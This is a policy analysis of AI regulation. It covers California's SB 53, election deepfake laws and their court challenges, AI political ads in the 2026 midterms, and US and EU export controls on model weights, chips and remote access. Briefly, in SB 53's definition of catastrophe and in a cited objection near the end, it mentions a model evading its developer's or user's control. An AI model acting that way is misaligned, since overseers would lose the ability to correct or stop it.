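SB 53 has a training-compute trigger. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This is ten times the EU's threshold. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion parameters crosses it after about 33 trillion training tokens. Later fine-tuning also counts toward the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by training in stages. Training the model in the EU example, which took 3 × 10^25 operations, would bring the EU's heaviest duties but none under SB 53.

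Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the compute threshold. When the Biden administration first used it in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will have crossed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold can also miss small models trained to imitate large ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from January 2027, but it can't change the threshold.

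### The definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
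2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and the model's actions as if any one of them were enough. The statute requires both casualties and an action by the model, so it is much narrower than the list implies.

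| Imagined event | Enough harm in one incident? | One of the three actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Police have a model list everyone likely to attend a protest | No | No |
| An army has a model choose a building to bomb, an officer reviews and approves the strike, and 60 people die | Yes | No |
| A campaign's fake video starts a riot in which 70 people are badly hurt | Yes | No |
| A false story written by a model wipes $5 billion off a company's share price | No, because SB 53 doesn't count lost share value | No |
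| An unsupervised AI agent breaks into a phone company to copy call records and does $2 billion of damage | Yes | Yes |

Only the last event meets the definition, because of the break-in and the damage. If the phone company had sold the same records to the police, and the police had used a model to analyse them, the result would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, however many people the records covered.

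Ordinary surveillance fails nearly every part of SB 53's test. Loss of privacy doesn't count as injury or property damage, the harm rarely comes from a single incident, and a human officer usually directs the work. Political campaigning fails the test for similar reasons, since the law doesn't count harm to the integrity of an election.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep an incident on a classified network secret, the developer could presumably withhold the report that California would otherwise require.

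### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

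Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

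California lets companies set the thresholds but can fine them for breaking their own rules. This is an improvement on a voluntary promise, although it gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that added a threshold for mass surveillance would gain no legal benefit from it. The attorney general might not be able to enforce that threshold either, because SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

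SB 53 addresses ordinary uses in one provision, which requires developers to state a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use when they release it. The public can therefore see the standard usage policy, but probably not special terms like those Anthropic gave the Pentagon. A developer that published a ban on surveillance and never enforced it would not violate SB 53, though it might violate consumer protection law.

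New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's frontier model law. It requires AI companies to publish information on their safeguards and report safety incidents (WYSU, 2026). Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's own definition of a frontier model had included some smaller models derived from larger ones, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's definition, according to Maldonado.

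### The case for leaving out privacy

Maldonado argues that frontier AI laws were never designed to protect privacy or civil rights, and that legislators should not expand them to do so. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data come from how people use a system, so Maldonado thinks they belong in laws that apply to use. Examples include Colorado's statute on automated decisions, changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. Maldonado warns that adding these harms to a frontier law would turn a special regime for a few models into a catch-all.

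The legislature's findings in SB 53 support this reading, since they list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not surveillance or elections. The division also makes practical sense, because testing a model doesn't show whether the hospital or the police unit will use it.

But the argument works only if the other laws exist and cover the relevant users. California's rules on automated decisions come from its consumer privacy law, which applies to businesses but not to police forces. Other state laws restrict how the police obtain phone records and share number-plate data, but they do much less to limit how the police use a model on records they already hold. SB 53 is not to blame for this gap, but a company's compliance with it does not show whether the company's model is being used for surveillance.

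### Two laws against election deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but fabricated image, recording or video of a real person. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an imitation of Harris's voice. Newsom responded that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Two months later he signed both election laws.

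| | AB 2655 | AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it bound | Large online platforms | Anyone who distributed an election ad or similar message |
| What triggered it | Deceptive media that showed a candidate saying something they hadn't said and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances | Knowingly distributing certain deceptive media with malice, within 120 days before an election and in some cases 60 days after |
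| What it required | Platforms had to block the media | People had to refrain from distributing it and to label satire |
| Why the judge struck it down | It conflicted with a federal statute | It violated the First Amendment |

The table's description of AB 2655 is based on MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, and its trigger for AB 2839 is based on Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Both laws had use triggers, so they would also have applied to a fake made with ten-year-old software.

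Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the election deepfake laws. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's X Corp. also sued, and Judge John Mendez in Sacramento heard the cases.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025 because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress could amend Section 230 to allow such laws, but they would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The ruling did not decide whether AB 2655 met that requirement.

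AB 2839 restricted speech because of its content. Such a law must usually be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling public interest. Fair elections are such an interest, but AB 2839 also covered satire, which it allowed only with a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the U.S. District Court suspended most of the law and found that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's case.

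Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, then struck down AB 2839 in full. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by the legal group that represents Kohls, he also found the law too vague. The law's reach depended partly on whether a video was likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. Most attack ads are meant to do that, and a speaker can hardly know in advance whether a video is likely to.

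California asked Mendez to uphold AB 2839, and EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported the state. The best argument for such a law is that the victim of a fake may have no time to answer it. If a convincing fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday election, some people will vote before they hear the denial. That is a good reason to restrict fakes in the last few days before the vote, but a poor reason to start restricting them four months ahead.

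California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. It filed its opening brief on AB 2655 on 12 January 2026, and the challengers filed their answer on 11 March, which is the latest step HLLI describes. The challengers argue that Mendez was right about Section 230 and that the law also violates free speech, so California could win on Section 230 and still lose the appeal.

### Why political uses are harder to regulate

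The First Amendment limits how governments can regulate political speech, but it doesn't stop a private company from setting terms for its own product. OpenAI can therefore forbid campaigns from using its models for mass texts to voters. A California statute imposing the same rule would restrict true statements and sincere opinions, which have even stronger protection than deepfakes, so the strictest US rules on AI campaigning may have to come from companies.

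If California forbade its own police to use AI to build profiles of protesters, it would be limiting its own power rather than anyone's speech. A legislature therefore has much more constitutional freedom to regulate the police unit in the earlier example than to regulate the campaign, although SB 53 affects neither.

States can also write narrower election rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court indicated that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead people about how to vote. A ban on fake recordings of election officials giving the wrong polling date would be easier to defend than AB 2839, because a court can check whether the date is wrong. The Supreme Court has also upheld laws that make political ads name their sponsors, which gives some support to requiring labels on AI-generated ads, as long as the label doesn't overwhelm the ad's message.

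### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter for the $187 million figure, which is more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

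Campaigns paid the $187 million to show the ads, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the AI contributed. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and others used it to show an opponent giving a speech that never happened.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted such ads during the campaign. The table combines figures from the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, from May, and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), from September, with October figures from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

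| Count published | AI ads found | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The share of ads with a disclaimer fell as the election approached. Of the 56 ads added between September and October, about nine seem to have had one. The share among all AI ads may be lower, because the researchers found some by searching for disclaimers, and an unlabelled ad with a few AI-generated background shots is easy to miss.

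However, an ad without a disclaimer was not necessarily illegal. No federal law requires one, and Greenwood reports that only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer for AI content in political ads. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame this patchwork of state laws for many of the missing disclaimers.

Voters would mostly welcome stricter rules on deception. Greenwood cites a poll by a political consultants' foundation in which 95% of likely voters said campaigns should not use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But a label may not undo the effect of such a video. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Wesleyan project co-director Travis Ridout says false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-generated.

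### Texas and Oregon

Texas has one of the strictest laws on election deepfakes, but it applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election. According to the television station KEYT, the 2019 statute allows up to a year in jail for making such a video with intent to deceive and having it published in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

Around Labor Day, the US Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, released an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, read fake Bible passages, according to the San Antonio Current. The 30-day period before the election didn't begin until 4 October, about four weeks later. A prosecutor would have to show that the campaign was still distributing the video once the period began, and that it meant to deceive viewers, not just mock Talarico. A bill in the Texas Legislature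 proposed removing the 30-day limit.

The law may not have applied to that race. The Dallas Express reports that it covers only state-level elections, though the provision refers simply to "a candidate" and "an election". It could also face a constitutional challenge. A Texas court struck down a neighbouring provision for restricting too much legitimate speech, including satire, but the National Law Review suggests that the deepfake clause is specific enough that it might survive.

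In another ad, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI-generated Talarico reading Talarico's real past statements, with a watermark disclosing the use of AI. A disclosure rule handles this well, because viewers learn that the footage is synthetic and the party can still quote its opponent. A court applying a ban would have to decide whether a fake performance of real statements is deceptive.

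Oregon's law requires disclosure of AI in political ads. OPB (2026) reported in July that the secretary of state's office was investigating videos that Jonathan Lockwood had posted while running in a Republican primary for Congress. By then, Lockwood had lost the primary. Any penalty may deter future candidates, but it would come too late to inform voters in that primary.

State deepfake laws generally cover synthetic images, audio and video, so they usually wouldn't apply to the text messages in the earlier campaign example. The Wesleyan count covers television and online ads, so it would exclude those messages too, as well as the kind of chatbot conversations that researchers test in persuasion experiments.

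### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws on AI, but as of December 2026 it has not passed a general law that does so. SB 53 therefore remains in force, as do the state election laws that no court has blocked.

President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. EPIC has opposed every federal pre-emption move since then and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The claim is right about executive orders, which can't repeal a state statute, but a little too strong about federal agencies, which can override state law where Congress has given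 them that power.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill in the House of Representatives that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would pre-empt only laws on development, so a law against distributing deepfakes, which regulates use, would probably survive, but SB 53 would be an obvious target because it regulates developers. The 2025 order proposed that federal legislation leave states free to decide how their own governments use AI, which would protect limits on police use.

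Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though Trump can still veto their bills. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can already let developers meet a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

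## Export controls

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge go to another country, whereas the EU and California laws mostly apply within their own territory. Export controls deal largely with dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials have decades of experience judging the buyer as well as the item.

### The item, the buyer and the purpose

An export regime asks three questions about a sale:

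1. What is the item? Governments publish long lists of controlled items with technical specifications, such as the precision of a machine tool.
2. Who will receive it?
3. What will the recipient do with it?

Export rules about an item resemble capability triggers, since they depend on what the item can do. Rules about the recipient are user triggers. A company in Ohio can usually sell an office laptop to a bakery in Shanghai without a licence, but it needs one to sell the same laptop to a Chinese military intelligence unit. Rules about the purpose are end-use controls. The Ohio company would need a licence to sell an ordinary pump to anyone in the world if it knew the buyer would use it to make nerve gas.

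Under an export regime, a government official rather than the seller's staff decides whether a sale can proceed, and can block it because of the buyer or the intended use. Frontier safety frameworks rarely consider either factor.

US rules also make it risky for a seller not to ask how a product will be used, because they define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of the facts. Where an end-use control applies, a company takes a risk if it hears that a police force wants to sort ten million private messages and doesn't ask whose they are.

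### Surveillance items on the Wassenaar list

In 2011, reporters entered an internet monitoring centre in Tripoli and found that the French company Amesys had supplied equipment for it to Muammar Gaddafi's government. Western governments responded partly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control and then write those lists into their own laws.

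In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software and network surveillance to its control list. In 2019 they added software that police use to analyse communications.

| Entry | What it covers | A general-purpose model | A product built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software (2013) | Systems specially designed to create, deliver or control software that defeats a device's protections | Not covered | Covered if it is made for breaking into devices |
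| Network surveillance (2013) | Systems that extract and index messages from a national-scale internet network, and are specially designed to search by personal identifiers and map people's relationships | Not covered | Covered if it does all of this |
| Police monitoring software (2019) | Software specially designed for police to search data that they receive from a phone company through a standard interface, and to map contacts or track movements | Not covered | Covered if it does all of this |

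The police data unit in the earlier example does much of what the 2019 entry describes, but it uses a model that the developer built to match any records, including a hospital's. The Wassenaar list doesn't define "specially designed". The US definition roughly covers items that the developer gave properties peculiarly responsible for the listed function, but it excludes some software made for general use.

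This test depends mostly on why somebody built the item, so a developer that makes its model more general also makes it easier to export. A simple program that only charts who phoned whom for detectives may need an export licence, while a far more capable model that can draw the same charts among many other tasks does not.

The narrow wording helps avoid restricting legitimate uses. When the US proposed a broad version of the intrusion software entry in 2015, security researchers objected that it would cover the tools they use to find and report flaws. The US withdrew the proposal, and the Wassenaar members narrowed the entry in 2017. The US published its rule on the 2013 entries in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to them. An entry covering every model that can sort messages would cause a similar problem for far more people.

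The members are also unlikely to agree on a new entry for AI surveillance soon, because they decide by consensus and Russia is a member.

### Article 5 of the EU regulation

Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, partly makes up for the limits of the list by applying to cyber-surveillance items that are not on it.

An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities tell it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns from its own checks that the customer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states can extend the duty to exporters that only suspect such a use.

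Internal repression is much closer to the harm from mass surveillance than any harm in a frontier safety framework. But the regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through their data. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the item may have other uses.

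A developer that adapts a model to flag disloyal messages for an interior ministry would probably be exporting a cyber-surveillance item. If the developer sold the ministry its ordinary model, Article 5 would not apply, even if the developer knew that the ministry would use the model for the same purpose. The article's end-use control covers only cyber-surveillance items, and a general-purpose model is not one.

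### US rules on foreign security agencies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, has restricted exports for foreign military intelligence since 2021. Sellers need a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, listed or not, if they know it is for a military intelligence unit or purpose in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

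A related rule bars Americans and US companies from "supporting" such units without a licence. Support includes providing a service that they know may help the unit, so the rule can apply even if no item crosses a border. This rule matters more than the list of surveillance items for a company selling access to a model over the internet.

The definition covers the intelligence branches of armed forces but leaves out most interior ministries and police forces, which are the agencies most likely to monitor a country's own population.

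The US can also add specific organisations to its Entity List, which imposes special licence requirements on sales to them. In October 2019 it listed Xinjiang's public security bureau, a number of local police bodies under it, and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. These restrictions apply to a police force only after US officials have learned what it is doing and decided to list it.

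In July 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required sellers to get a licence before sending any item on the US control list to "foreign-security end users" in countries under a US arms embargo. This category covered agencies with powers such as arresting, detaining, monitoring or searching people, from national ministries to local police stations, as well as outside laboratories and data centres that did such work for them. A companion proposal covered civilian intelligence agencies, and BIS also proposed a control on face-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance.

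BIS took comments on the proposed rule on foreign security agencies until September 2024, but the Biden administration left office the following January without adopting it. The broad export rule that BIS issued in November 2026, described below, did not revive the proposal.

The proposal would have filled part of an obvious gap, but less than its name suggests. It would have missed many governments that spy on their critics, because they are not under a US arms embargo. It would also have applied only to listed items, so an unlisted item, such as an ordinary language model, would still not have needed a licence under the rule. Like other user triggers, the rule would have covered harmless purchases too, such as listed equipment for a police radio network, and officials would have had to identify these when reviewing licence applications.

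### The control on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration added a control on AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, placed export controls on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. It covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California later used in SB 53.

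The rule combined this training-compute trigger with user triggers. Companies from a group of close US allies could receive the weights fairly easily, but BIS would presumptively refuse licences for exports to countries under an arms embargo. The rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the control on weights. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that industry and US allies had protested the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the entry for weights.

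Closed weights no longer have their own entry on the US export control list, but the general rules still restrict sending them to, for example, a Chinese military intelligence unit. Published weights are largely outside US export controls.

Losing the entry does little to weaken the control of surveillance. The entry would have made it harder to move a frontier model to a data centre abroad, but a ministry can analyse its citizens' messages without the weights by sending the messages to the developer's servers. Developers of closed models also have strong commercial reasons not to give customers their weights.

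### Remote access to chips

Export controls on advanced chips had a similar weakness. They restricted who could buy the chips but not who could use them remotely.

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

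Chinese AI companies could therefore legally rent Nvidia chips that they weren't allowed to buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they did so, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

Even the rule on buying chips had become uncertain. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the company itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an enforcement gap of about 18 months may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap existed.

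The November rule extends this ownership test to rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a foreign data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

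BIS calls this an end-use control, and it depends on what the data centre will do with the chips. But it works mainly as a user trigger for the company renting the computing power. A Chinese company training a weather model counts towards the limit just as one training a military model does.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is a true use trigger. It is slightly odd from a privacy standpoint, since these systems use data on the behaviour of millions of people to predict what each will do next.

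The rule defines significant computing power as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or across linked ones.

Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. But reading text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. If the customer used a model with 100 billion parameters to read the million personal files in the earlier example, it would need:

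2 × 100 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens = 4 × 10^21 operations

At that speed, the chips could do this in less than four hours. The threshold seriously hinders training a frontier model but does little to prevent the use of one for surveillance.

Nor did BIS write the rule to stop surveillance. Its examples of harmful uses are more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". This is close to the list of harms in the frontier frameworks, and it doesn't mention governments that monitor their own people. A BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as aligning the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US regulations now use for AI, under an executive order.)

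The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| What a company wants to do | US export rule |
|---|---|
| Sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere | Needs a licence |
| Send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence because of the risk of smuggling to other countries, with an exemption for US-owned recipients if the seller reports the transaction |
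| Send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that will rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | Needs a licence, except for commercial recommender systems |
| Send a closed model's weights abroad | No specific control, but rules on particular recipients and uses still apply |
| Let a foreign customer use a model on a US server | Usually not an export |

### The bills in Congress

The **Remote Access Security Act** would most directly change the rule on foreign use of US servers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to the banking committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

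The House text of US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to an item over a network if the secretary of commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. Nothing would change for customers until the department wrote a rule. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) makes the bill sound more sweeping, summarising it as prohibiting foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence.

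But that power could extend well beyond chips. Export law also treats software and technology as items, so the department could plausibly regulate foreign access to a model on a US server. It could also restrict a foreign ministry's use of a model for surveillance on foreign policy grounds, which include human rights. The bill would thus allow a use trigger for the kind of sale that current rules miss, though its supporters are mainly concerned with China's access to computing power.

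The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Cloud companies are well placed to notice such misuse, but they have little reason to look for it if reporting is voluntary, especially when the customer is large.

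Three other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, have better prospects because congressional leaders want to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the plan as an escalation of the technology rivalry. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose approval was needed, agreed to the plan on 3 December.

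The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The US currently lets Nvidia sell its older H200 chips to China case by case. BIS revised its policy for reviewing chip licences in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way for officials to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them, such as software that confirms a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version also allows "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for if they were predictable. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A location check also can't show who is renting the chip over the internet or what they are doing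 with it.

### A foreign ministry sorts its citizens' messages

Suppose the interior ministry of a country under no US arms embargo buys access to an American company's model, which runs in a US data centre. The ministry has collected ten million text messages from phone companies, and it uses the model to sort them by whether the writer supports the opposition.

The ministry sends in text and gets back labels such as "supporter" or "critic". No item on the export control list is transferred, because the weights and chips stay where they are. Export law would apply to the answers if they contained controlled technical knowledge, such as how to build a missile guidance system, but a list of people's political views is not controlled technology.

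US export rules don't cover the ministry as a buyer either, unless it is on the Entity List or is doing work for military intelligence in one of the specified countries. Separate US sanctions can forbid companies from providing any service to a named organisation. The Treasury imposed such sanctions on Cuba's interior ministry in January 2021, but few interior ministries are under them.

The remaining possibility is that remote access itself is an export. Under BIS's long-standing view it isn't, because the ministry can't download the model. Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows this view but doesn't entirely overturn it. The rule restricts advanced chips that go to foreign data centres, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the US.

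The American company therefore appears to need no licence, even if the ministry has said exactly what it plans to do. Small changes to the facts alter the answer:

| Change to the example | Does the US company need a licence? |
|---|---|
| It installs the weights on the ministry's own computers | Usually not for the weights, though sending them is an export. Any advanced chips may need one. |
| It sells the ministry a finished product that meets the police monitoring entry | Generally yes, because the product is a listed item |
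| The customer is a Chinese military intelligence unit | Yes, because the company would be providing support |
| The ministry is in China, but the model still runs in the US | Not because of the chip rule, though the Entity List or sanctions may apply |

If an EU company sold the ministry the same service, it would be easier to argue that remote use is covered, because the EU regulation counts making software available electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. But the sale would still fall outside Article 5, since the model is not specially designed for covert surveillance.

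Enforcement would be difficult even with a better rule. Customs officers can open a crate, and US officials can visit a factory abroad to check that a machine is still there. Neither method works for a message sent to a server that returns a label a second later. Apart from the user, only the developer is likely to see the request, so the government would depend on the developer's monitoring, with the gaps and loss of privacy already described.

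The ministry could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. That model would be less capable, but sorting short messages by political opinion doesn't require the best one.

### Company bans by country and owner

AI companies can restrict remote access to their models without waiting for a government to classify it as an export. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block API traffic from countries it doesn't support, including China. Eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so the same trigger, the customer's country, had different effects depending on which company sold the service.

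A ban based on location also does little to stop a Chinese company from using a model through an office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its restrictions to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. It argued that such companies may have to share data with their governments and could use its models to help foreign militaries or to develop competing AI. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

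This private user trigger applied directly to the use of a model, more than a year before BIS applied its own ownership test to rented computing. The tests are similar but not identical:

| | Anthropic's ban | BIS rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of Anthropic's models | Advanced chips for data centres abroad that rent out computing power |
| Which customers it targets | Those with more than 50% ownership by companies from unsupported regions | Those based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there |
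| Smallest amount it covers | None | About 760 H100 chips |
| Who can change it | Anthropic | The US government |

Anthropic's ban covers a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore that wants to schedule appointments, but not the interior ministry in the example if Anthropic supports the ministry's country. In that case, only the usage policy would prohibit the surveillance. The ban makes sense as a precaution against a rival state, and it also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, but ownership is a poor guide to which customers will spy on their own citizens.

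It also requires Anthropic to find out who owns its customers, which is easy for a subsidiary of a well-known company but much harder for a private company whose owner uses somebody else's name. Anthropic doesn't have a government's power to demand the records.

### Customers in the same country

Export rules don't apply when an American company sells a model to an American agency for use in the United States. The agency could use the model to sort ten million Americans' messages the same way the foreign ministry does. Surveillance law, the agency's own policies and the contract determine whether it is allowed to.

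The EU's export rules have a similar limit. If a French company sells surveillance software to the Hungarian interior ministry, Article 5 of those rules doesn't apply, because the software stays inside the EU. The AI Act may apply, unless its national security exclusion covers the use.

Since 2020 BIS has considered human rights when it reviews most licence applications. It could therefore refuse a licence to sell police monitoring software to a foreign government because that government would probably use it against protesters. A US police department could buy the same software without anyone applying for a licence.

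## Proposals for other triggers

Researchers and legislators disagree about what should trigger the rules on AI that companies sell within their own country. Some would base the trigger on the model or its use, and others on the company that built the model, the cloud it runs on or the data it processes.

### Models or uses

Supporters of regulating models point out that very few companies can build the most capable ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the US at five to ten. A regulator can check ten companies' models before release, but it could hardly check what millions of customers do with them afterwards. Acting early matters most when nobody can undo the harm. For example, a developer can't recall published weights, and punishing the person who released a virus doesn't end the epidemic.

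NVIDIA and IBM have suggested instead that existing regulators handle AI in their own industries, so the aviation regulator would oversee AI in aircraft and the medical regulator would oversee AI in medicine. Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* objects that people can misuse a general-purpose model in many industries at once, that such models improve unusually fast, and that they might evade human control. No single industry's regulator is responsible for those problems.

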